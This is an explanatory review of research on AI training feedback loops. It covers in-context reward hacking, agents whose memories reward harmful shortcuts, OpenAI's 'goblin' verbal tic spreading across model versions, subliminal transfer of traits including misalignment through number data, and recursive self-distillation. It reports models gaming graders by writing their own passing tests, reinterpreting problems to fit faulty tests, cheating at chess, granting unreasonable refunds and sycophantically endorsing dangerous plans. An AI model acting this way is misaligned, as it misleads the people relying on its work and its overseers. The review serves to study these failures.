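A faster loop can run inside a single task, where a model writes something, receives feedback and repeatedly revises its work while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when the feedback improves but the work doesn't, or when harmful side effects appear. In an early demonstration by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024), a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement among simulated people. Engagement rose, but the tweets also became more toxic, according to a summary in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024).

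Pan, He and colleagues looked for a failure on the main goal. They had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge, revising 23 college application essays five times under a written marking guide. Human experts scored the essays with the same guide. The judge's scores rose well above the experts' scores, which fell in the last round. The experts saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation.

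The shared conversation history seems to have caused much of the gap. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the history gave scores close to the humans'. When the author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, which suggested that more capable models might be less prone to the problem.

Later models still make related mistakes when the feedback is wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, revised their programs over several rounds, seeing one failed test each time, and all six became less accurate. GPT-5 tended to follow whichever test it had just seen and then reverse the change, while Claude's accuracy kept falling. Most models rarely wrote the wrong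 answer directly into the program and more often reinterpreted the problem so that the faulty test seemed to make sense, which is harder for a user to spot.

Training changed how strongly the models followed bad feedback. Ordinary RL on programming tasks raised Qwen3 8B's identified hacking errors from 229 to 855. When Chen and colleagues added examples with faulty tests to the training data, the number fell to 85. The model trained on this data did slightly worse on a separate set of harder problems, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to accept correct feedback.

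More rounds can make the problem worse. An earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly optimise code against a test that was easy to run. The share of cases in which the test score improved without a real gain rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that an error in the score can be rare in a model's original output and become common once a developer optimises for that score. The paper adds that an incomplete score doesn't make hacking inevitable.

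In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), reward hacking declined even though a numerical grade determined which of the agents' changes were kept. The agents improved by repeatedly rewriting their harness, the software that surrounds a model and directs its work. Reward hacking fell from earlier to later selected agents on 38 programming cases outside the selection test. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the decline.

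Memory can carry such effects from one task to the next. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings they received. It behaved much as before until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had adopted a rule linking refunds to good ratings, and its rate of unsafe behaviour had risen sharply. The researchers tested it on only ten requests every ten rounds, so they could not measure the change precisely.

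They also gave seven models histories that linked a shortcut with past success, such as reassuring patients instead of assessing them. On average, the models took actions that harmed the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the figure measures susceptibility and can't show how often the problem would arise in practice. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the rate to 51.4%. Erasing the memory should remove the effect, unless the developer has already used the agent's conversations to train a successor.

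## How did a verbal habit spread from one ChatGPT personality to later models?

Between November 2025 and April 2026, several successive OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. Most tics are hard to count because the same words also have ordinary uses, but this one is easier to count because users rarely ask about goblins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

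### From an odd word to a suspect

After GPT-5.1 launched in November, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how often either word appeared before the launch, so the rise could have started from one answer in a thousand or one in a million. At the time, the company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

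GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. Users could choose a style for ChatGPT, and each style came with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. The number of mentions per response, compared with all other responses, was therefore

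(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 26.7/0.34 ≈ 78 times as high.

A playful prompt explains some of this gap, but not why the habit grew so fast. According to OpenAI's chart, goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality rose about 40-fold (3,881%) from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. They rose by 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying the habit, though a newer model might simply follow the same prompt more closely.

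### The audit of the rewards

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses the model had written during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. This controlled for the task, because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, prompt these words more often and may also earn different rewards. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the data sets.

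If the words had no connection with the reward, the figure should be about 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of data sets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% after rounding is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. A fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 21 tosses about once in 75 attempts. Live traffic had also pointed to Nerdy before the audit, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

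The audit doesn't show that the words themselves caused the higher reward. Responses that mentioned goblins may have been more playful overall, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could test this by scoring the same response twice, once with "goblin" and once with "bug", but it reports no such test. The habit could become more common in either case, as farewells did at Meta.

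Outsiders cannot repeat the audit without access to OpenAI's rewards and training data. They could only look for the habit itself, which small tests can easily miss. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which five GPT models were each asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Only two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, and the post presents the results of this and similar tests as evidence against RLHF as the cause. However, if a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a sample of ten will contain no mention 90% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 300 answers. The post also notes that LM Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, had found evidence of the habit in its much larger traffic.

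### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. But a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training under one prompt can change its answers under others. The idealised reward formula doesn't capture this effect because it treats each prompt separately, so a reward under one prompt leaves answers under all others unchanged.

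OpenAI looked for this by tracking how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. This fits with mentions still being heavily concentrated in Nerdy answers. Suppose 78 in 10,000 Nerdy answers mention a goblin, compared with one in 10,000 other answers. If both rates quadruple, other answers mention goblins more often than before, but the Nerdy rate is still 78 times as high.

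The parallel rise is good evidence of transfer but not proof, because another reward that favoured creature words under every prompt would produce the same pattern. Only a training run without the Nerdy reward could rule that out, and OpenAI doesn't report one. The uneven changes in live traffic, including declines under two personalities, suggest that a personality's own prompt or training could limit the habit.

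In Williams and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, harmful advice stayed largely confined to the 2% of users who rewarded it. One likely reason is that the other users rated such advice poorly, so training discouraged the model from giving it to them. OpenAI doesn't mention a comparable penalty for out-of-place references to goblins in ordinary answers.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a habit stays in the setting where a model learned it. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers that all mentioned goblins. Each training run used a single system prompt, and the team then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under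 that prompt and 39.4% under others.

More distinctive prompts tended to confine the habit. The researchers measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its state with no added system prompt. For the goblin habit and three other behaviours, a greater distance before training correlated with less spread afterwards. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

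A model's earlier training can cause mentions of goblins to spread even from a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy's, which this evidence suggests might otherwise have contained them. The table shows this effect in the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three specific training prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
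| With no added prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no added prompt, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first stage of training alone does not explain the result in the last row. In a model that already mentioned goblins, training under the specific prompt raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts by about 22 percentage points, but in a model without that history, the rate under other prompts was 0.4% after the same training. Earlier training on one behaviour also made a different behaviour spread more widely, though the size of the effect varied.

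Zhao and colleagues also tested whether they could contain the habit by repeating the "helpful assistant" training with a penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no added prompt. In Qwen, the rate of goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. These results help explain the spread at OpenAI, but they can't predict its size because they come from small models that saw a goblin in every training example.

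Developers often want this kind of transfer. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes adding a small amount of data on beneficial traits to RL training. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it improved in areas the added data did not cover.

### From rewarded answers to training examples

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses happen to contain creature words. Those words become more common in rollouts, the responses a model writes during training. OpenAI uses some rollouts as examples for SFT, and a model trained on those examples produces the words more readily. That model can then write the rollouts for another round.

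The company searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Counting words alone would have wrongly included those frogs in the habit. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both how often an expression occurs and how often its use is unwarranted.

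Copying outputs exactly only maintains a habit, as in the idealised case in the second section. The habit grows only if something else amplifies it, such as a reward that favours the phrase or a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring rollouts. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the rollouts it reused.

Reusing responses as training data lets a habit outlast the reward that produced it. Removing the Nerdy reward stops new mentions of goblins from earning a bonus, but the old examples remain in the data until someone removes them. Reuse can also move a habit into a new setting. If a developer stores a Nerdy response without its system prompt, the next model learns it as an ordinary answer. Based on Zhao and colleagues' results, this could make the effects of later training under a playful prompt spread more widely. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts with the reused responses,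 so this remains a possibility.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's traffic dropped. If Nerdy's former users then saw goblins as often as everyone else did, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. Retiring the personality removed the prompt under which the habit was strongest, so the drop didn't require any change to the model's parameters. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words.

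GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause of the habit.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5.5 has a new base model. If OpenAI trained it from scratch, GPT-5.5 didn't inherit GPT-5.4's parameters, so the habit must have come through something else the two models shared, most likely training data or rewards. The creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data support this explanation, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was also active during part of GPT-5.5's training.

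When training runs overlap, a fault can persist through several versions. Suppose a developer starts a new model every two months and each takes six months to train. If users discover a fault on the day a model is released, the next two models are already in training. If the developer takes another two months to find the cause, a third will have started. At Cursor, by contrast, each training round starts from the previous round's checkpoint, so a correction can take effect within hours.

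A developer can restart the affected runs, correct them partway through or suppress the fault after training. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company used Codex's prompt to instruct the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction didn't remove the underlying tendency, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

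### Direct transfer or reused data?

OpenAI's account doesn't separate the spread that happened directly during RL from the spread through reused data. Separating them would take four otherwise identical training runs: with both the Nerdy reward and the reused responses, with neither, and with each alone. This would be very expensive at the scale of GPT-5.5, though running the experiment on a smaller model could give a rough answer.

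An RL experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a behaviour can spread from one prompt to others without reused data. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The grader had a flaw that let the model supply its own test and pass automatically. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, in 41.8% with no system prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. The researchers did not feed any of its outputs back through SFT, so RL alone spread the behaviour. However, the flaw was present under every prompt, and an expert-programmer prompt suits programming problems. A playful prompt may be further from ordinary chat, which would make direct transfer less likely.

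Reused data probably mattered more in GPT-5.5 than in earlier versions, since the habit continued after OpenAI removed the personality and, apparently, changed the base model. The evidence for GPT-5.1 is much weaker. OpenAI first saw the increase after that launch, but it didn't say which model it used for its published comparison with and without the Nerdy prompt.

The investigation also depended on the habit being harmless, strange enough for employees to report, and easy to find by searching for a few words. Flattery has no distinctive vocabulary, so a search of the training data would miss much of it. Some traits can even pass to a new model through data that doesn't contain them.

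## Can a trait pass to a new model through data that does not show it?

OpenAI could search GPT-5.5's training data for goblins because the habit appeared there in words. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described how a trait can pass to another model through data that contains no such words. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the model on those numbers, it became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

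### What a student model learns to match

Developers distil models to pass useful behaviour from a capable teacher to a student, which is often smaller and cheaper to run. The simplest method is SFT on text that the teacher wrote. For a prompt x and the teacher's answer y, the student minimises

−average of log p_S(y | x),

where p_S(y | x) is the probability that the student gives that answer.

The other common method uses the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. At each position, the student minimises

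sum over all tokens v of p_T(v) × log(p_T(v)/p_S(v)),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here measured from the teacher to the student.

Suppose the teacher gives the digit 7 a 50% chance of coming next, 3 a 30% chance and 9 almost all of the rest. Training on text gives the student only the digit the teacher wrote, while training on probabilities gives it all three figures and the tiny probabilities of every other token, including "owl". Either way, training pushes the student to match every feature of the teacher's output, whether or not the developer wanted it copied.

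### The experiment with numbers

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the original experiment on models that anyone can download. Their version had five steps:

1. A system prompt gives the teacher a trait, for example "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. The teacher continues 30,000 short number sequences.
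3. A filter rejects anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. A student that starts from the same model, without the prompt, learns to imitate those answers.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, without mentioning owls.

A control student gets the same training, but on numbers from a model that never had the owl prompt. Comparing the two students separates the effect of the prompt from any effect of training on numbers.

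Cloud and colleagues found that traits transferred through computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. Transfer also occurred when they trained the trait into the teacher instead of prompting for it, and misalignment passed to students in the same way as a preference for an animal. Many of their experiments used GPT-4.1 models that outsiders can no longer fine-tune, so later researchers have relied on open models.

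Liu, Dong and colleagues measured both kinds of trait in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). The table shows how often each model expressed a trait before and after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that was prompted to have that trait. The last row gives the share of valid answers that a classifier judged to be misaligned.

| Teacher's trait | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
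|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Prefers cats | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Prefers tigers | 7.9% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Gives malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Results also varied widely between repeated runs. For Qwen's preference for whales, the standard deviation was about 30 percentage points.

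A student that names owls more often may not have learned to like them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies of preferences used teachers that favoured the animal in question. Such studies don't show whether the student picks up the preference or only the concept. If it picks up only the concept, a teacher that hated owls might have a similar effect. This doubt applies less to the results for malicious answers, because those experiments measure how the student behaves.

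### A small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If the teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher has moved only slightly from them, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. This holds whatever the inputs are.

A version for squared error follows from equations in Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + δ the teacher's parameters. For an input x, the matrix J records how much each output changes when each parameter changes by one unit. If δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J × δ. A training step of size η then changes the student's parameters by

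Δ = η × Jᵀ × J × δ.

The product of this step with δ shows whether it points towards the teacher:

δᵀ × Δ = η × |J × δ|² ≥ 0.

The input x affects J, and therefore the size of the step, but a square can't be negative. So if the teacher got its trait from a single gradient step that reduced some training loss, the student's step can't increase that loss, to a first approximation. This is true even if the loss concerns owls and x is a list of numbers.

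The guarantee applies to the student's overall direction of change, not to each parameter. In an invented example, the teacher's first parameter has risen by 1 and its second by 2. On some input, the output rises by 0.2 per unit of the first parameter and falls by 0.05 per unit of the second, so the teacher's output is higher by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. With η = 1, the student's parameters change by 0.02 and −0.005, so the second moves away from the teacher's value. The dot product of the student's change with δ is still positive, at 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. A teacher that has changed in several ways could pass on some of those changes but not others.

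The effect also occurs without language, in a small image classifier. The classifier has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using only the first ten. The student learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It never sees a digit during training, yet it recognises digits much better than chance. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) explains that the only link between the two training runs is that they start from the same random parameters. Li and colleagues found that the transfer required this shared start.

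The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) therefore tracks throughout the student's training whether steps toward matching the spare outputs also improve digit recognition.

The theorem also leaves out the best-known case, in which the teacher gets its preference for owls from a system prompt. That teacher has the same parameters as the student before training, so δ is zero. Something else must explain how the effect of a temporary prompt becomes part of the student's parameters.

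### From a prompt to a lasting preference

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar pattern. When the researchers removed the pattern from the teacher but kept the prompt, students trained on that teacher's numbers showed almost no sign of the trait.

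This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen, adding the patterns for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model choose those animals, and student models trained on numbers did not learn to prefer them either.

Liu and colleagues studied how the preference builds up during training. For each number sequence r, they calculated a preference gap:

G = log P(r | owl prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompts).

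A positive gap means that an owl-loving model is more likely than a neutral one to produce the sequence. Among sequences written under the owl prompt, the average gap equals an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it must be positive unless the prompt changes nothing.

An invented example shows why nobody would notice this in a single sequence. Suppose a neutral model chooses between 3 and 7 with equal probability, while the owl prompt raises the chance of 7 to 60%. Each 7 adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 to the gap and each 3 adds log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, for an average of 0.02 per number. The resulting signal is a third as large as the typical chance variation in a sequence of ten numbers, but 32 times as large in 10,000 such sequences.

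The measurements show a similar build-up. The correlation between a sequence's gap and its immediate effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27. But when the researchers sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Penalising movement in that direction during training cut Qwen's preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and its malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, which is good evidence that the movement causes much of the behaviour.

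In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), Simon Schrodi and colleagues looked for the parts of the data that transmit the trait. They identified "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different biases would write different next tokens. The effect disappeared when they excluded those tokens from training, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi's team also traced the effect to the network's early layers.

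These signals are hard to filter out. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary sequences from those of a teacher that preferred pandas, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Disrupting the order of the numbers doesn't reliably work either. Cloud and colleagues greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano by shuffling numbers between answers. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the frequency of each number was often enough to pass on the trait. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, a family of small research models, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another family.

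Rewriting the data has also had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites Schrodi and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing destroyed the signal, while Liu and colleagues cite later work in which a trait survived rewriting.

A single steering vector may not account for everything that students learn. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), who include three of the original authors, trained a Qwen teacher to count letters. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, after removing anything about spelling or counting. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector they could find raised it only to 48.8%. That vector failed completely on counts larger than those in its training data, where the student got 11.1% right.

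### Why transfer mostly fails between different models

When the teacher and student start from different parameters, the same input gives them different matrices, J_T and J_S. The teacher's change affects its output through J_T, but the student adjusts its parameters through J_S. The product in the theorem is then no longer a square, so it can be negative. In Blank and colleagues' terms, the two models represent the same concept differently, so a pattern of numbers linked to cats in one may not be linked to cats in the other.

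Liu and colleagues tested every pairing of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Each student trained on the 10,000 sequences, out of a teacher's 40,000, that had the highest preference gap according to the student itself. With Qwen as the teacher, the rates were:

| Student | Prefers owls | Gives malicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 45.2% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Dubiński and colleagues saw the same failure with letter counting. Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, reached 9.5% accuracy after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. It reached 80.9% when they trained it directly on letter counting, so it could learn the task.

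However, a trait can also pass between models that don't share a starting point. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of Pythia students on number sequences and counted those that ended with a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did so, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting parameters and pre-training data order, 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between different models was usually tiny, although a few students gained much more.

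The result was different when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. The student wrote ordinary text, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The text did not mention bears, but the teacher still gave "bear" an unusually high probability. In a version that compared only the teacher's likeliest tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it when a Pythia model with 160 million parameters taught one with 410 million. Much of the transfer therefore came from a preference that was visible in the teacher's probabilities, though not in the text.

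A trait can also pass between model families through natural language. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which this happened when the teacher answered questions on a broad range of subjects. Even after filtering, prose can contain hints of a preference that a list of numbers can't.

The most important question for a developer is whether the teacher and student come from the same trained model. A shared brand name does not guarantee this, because models of different sizes in one family have separate starting parameters. That difference should have limited hidden transfer when Meta used text from a 405-billion-parameter model to train a 70-billion-parameter one, though visible habits could still pass. The risk is greater when a developer builds several versions from one base model and trains the newest on answers from an earlier one, or uses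 self-distillation. Dubiński and colleagues cite studies in which sycophancy passed to students subliminally. Removing every flattering answer from the training data might therefore not be enough if a flattering version of the same model wrote the rest.

Changing the base model should weaken this hidden channel. If GPT-5.5 really had a new base, a hidden signal from GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have caused its goblins.

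### Where the effect is weak or absent

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the main finding in Qwen, but the effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model of similar size. They don't know why Ministral was barely affected. The effect also depended on the trait. Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour him, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But it became less likely to choose elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them.

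The training also changed behaviour other than preferences. Qwen normally refused to name a favourite politician 20–25% of the time, and it refused less often after this training. Among students trained on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, the share of valid answers to questions about favourite animals fell from about 99% to about 50%. A developer who checked only for the expected trait would have missed some of the damage.

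Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student model chose wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but 12.9% with no system prompt.

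Tang and colleagues' results contradict the strong version of this claim. They found transfer in a Pythia model after training all of its parameters, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. Their model was very small, though, and some training runs were long enough to damage its general language ability. Nief and colleagues' evidence that the effect is fragile still stands. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a LessWrong post, also reports that one change in the set-up can remove the effect, and adds that there is no reliable way to predict which traits will transfer.

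### Does it matter for ordinary training data?

Van der Weijden and colleagues consider unwanted transfer a concern for realistic distillation, but Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much it matters in production. Most of the experiments train a student entirely on one teacher's output, often in a single format. A developer would normally mix many tasks and sources and use much more data.

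Mixing the teacher's data with other data should weaken the signal. In the example with 3s and 7s, suppose a tenth of the sequences come from the owl-loving teacher and the rest come from a neutral copy. A student that matches the mixture perfectly writes 7 in 51% of cases instead of 60%. The owl preference may not shrink in proportion, because a small internal change may have no visible effect until it passes some threshold. Ordinary data may also include direct answers about animals, which could easily outweigh a faint signal in numbers.

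But realistic data could also strengthen transfer, because a varied data set may include tasks related to the trait. Dubiński and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. Transfer also doesn't always require many examples. When Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's probabilities, a few hundred texts, each used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

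The amount of data needed to pass on a complex behaviour varies widely. Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting student learned from 11,000 written answers, without the teacher's probabilities. A habit tied to a trigger was much harder to pass on through text alone. The team trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned from its probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts. A student that learned only from the written numbers first showed the habit after about 3.4 million examples. The team also used number sequences from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. Students trained on its probabilities cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

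Training on probabilities is a normal way to distil a model, so that part of the set-up is realistic. Some other choices were not realistic, such as applying LoRA only to certain layers, which strengthened transfer. A more direct test would keep an ordinary training mixture otherwise fixed, vary the share written by a teacher with a known trait, and compare students that start from the same base model as the teacher with students that don't. It would also need to train more than one generation of students, since in a deployed system each student can become the next teacher.

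## Does a trait grow when models are trained repeatedly on their own output?

Most experiments on hidden transfer stop after one student model. Two studies from 2026 instead trained models repeatedly on their own output, and their results seem to conflict. Roe and colleagues found that traits usually held steady or faded. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with two models that usually refused harmful requests and ended with models that complied with more than nine in ten of them. Differences in training method explain much of the conflict.

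### Copying usually preserves a trait or loses it

Roe and colleagues gave each seed model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"). In the SFT experiments, each model answered open-ended questions about everyday problems, and the next model learned to imitate those answers. Every cycle started from the original model, which had not been given the trait, so the trait could be passed on only through the answers.

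When each cycle passed on 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss trait stayed roughly level. In one set of runs it lasted for 20 cycles without growing. Smaller data sets gave erratic results. A lucky trait created with 24 examples grew when each cycle passed on 30 or 40 answers, but one created with 26 examples had almost vanished by the sixth cycle.

The team also trained models on free-form documents, which is closer to how developers train on internet text. Only 12 of 270 trials met the 15-point threshold for amplification. In Qwen3-32B, a misalignment trait grew when each cycle passed on 30 documents, but held steady or faded when each passed on 50.

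The researchers then repeated SFT settings in which a trait had grown, changing only the random choices made during sampling and training. With the same seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in only one of 170. This second result may overstate how fragile the effect is, because small changes in the seed training determined whether a model acquired hopelessness or sycophancy at all. Many retrained chains therefore probably started with little of the trait to amplify.

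When a trait grew, the text usually deteriorated too. One lucky chain ended in strings of emojis, and some hopeless models kept repeating the same apology. Roe and colleagues describe this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since a model that produces only emojis is useless. That argument fits sycophancy less well, because sycophantic models fell into repetitive praise but still wrote fluently while endorsing dangerous plans, such as a user's decision to stop taking medication.

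### Preference training that builds on itself

DPO gave a different result. In each pair of answers, Roe and colleagues took the chosen one from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. This stands in for users who always prefer the newest version. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, DPO minimises

−log σ(β × [log(p_new(y_c)/p_ref(y_c)) − log(p_new(y_r)/p_ref(y_r))]),

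where p_ref is the probability under a reference model and β acts like the penalty weight t in the reward formula. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, both relative to the reference.

In the main version, each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model. The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly in Qwen3-4B across a wide range of settings. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original model. Most of these models stayed coherent according to the judge, although in one typical run the sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle.

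When every cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The exception was training on a large data set with a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), and even then the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

The reward formula from the section on user ratings shows why the starting point could matter so much. In the example there, 10% of answers are agreeable at first, and a bonus B equal to the penalty weight t multiplies their odds by e. If the developer then makes the new model the reference for the next round, the odds after n rounds are

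q_n/(1 − q_n) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × e^{n × B/t}.

If the original model remains the reference, every round has the same best solution.

| Round | Reference reset to the latest model | Original model kept as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 45% | 23% |
| 3 | 69% | 23% |

Three rounds of training, with the reference reset after each round, have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty. Repeated curation works similarly in Ferbach and colleagues' formula.

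In the formula, the best solution depends on the reference model and not on the starting weights. Roe and colleagues always used the model that a cycle started from as its reference, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. A chain that continued from the latest weights but kept the original model as its reference would separate their effects.

The table also assumes a constant bonus, whereas in these experiments the preference followed the model. With unlimited pairs and perfect training, the DPO loss would lead to

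p_new(x) = p_ref(x) × (p_latest(x)/p_original(x))^{1/β} / Z,

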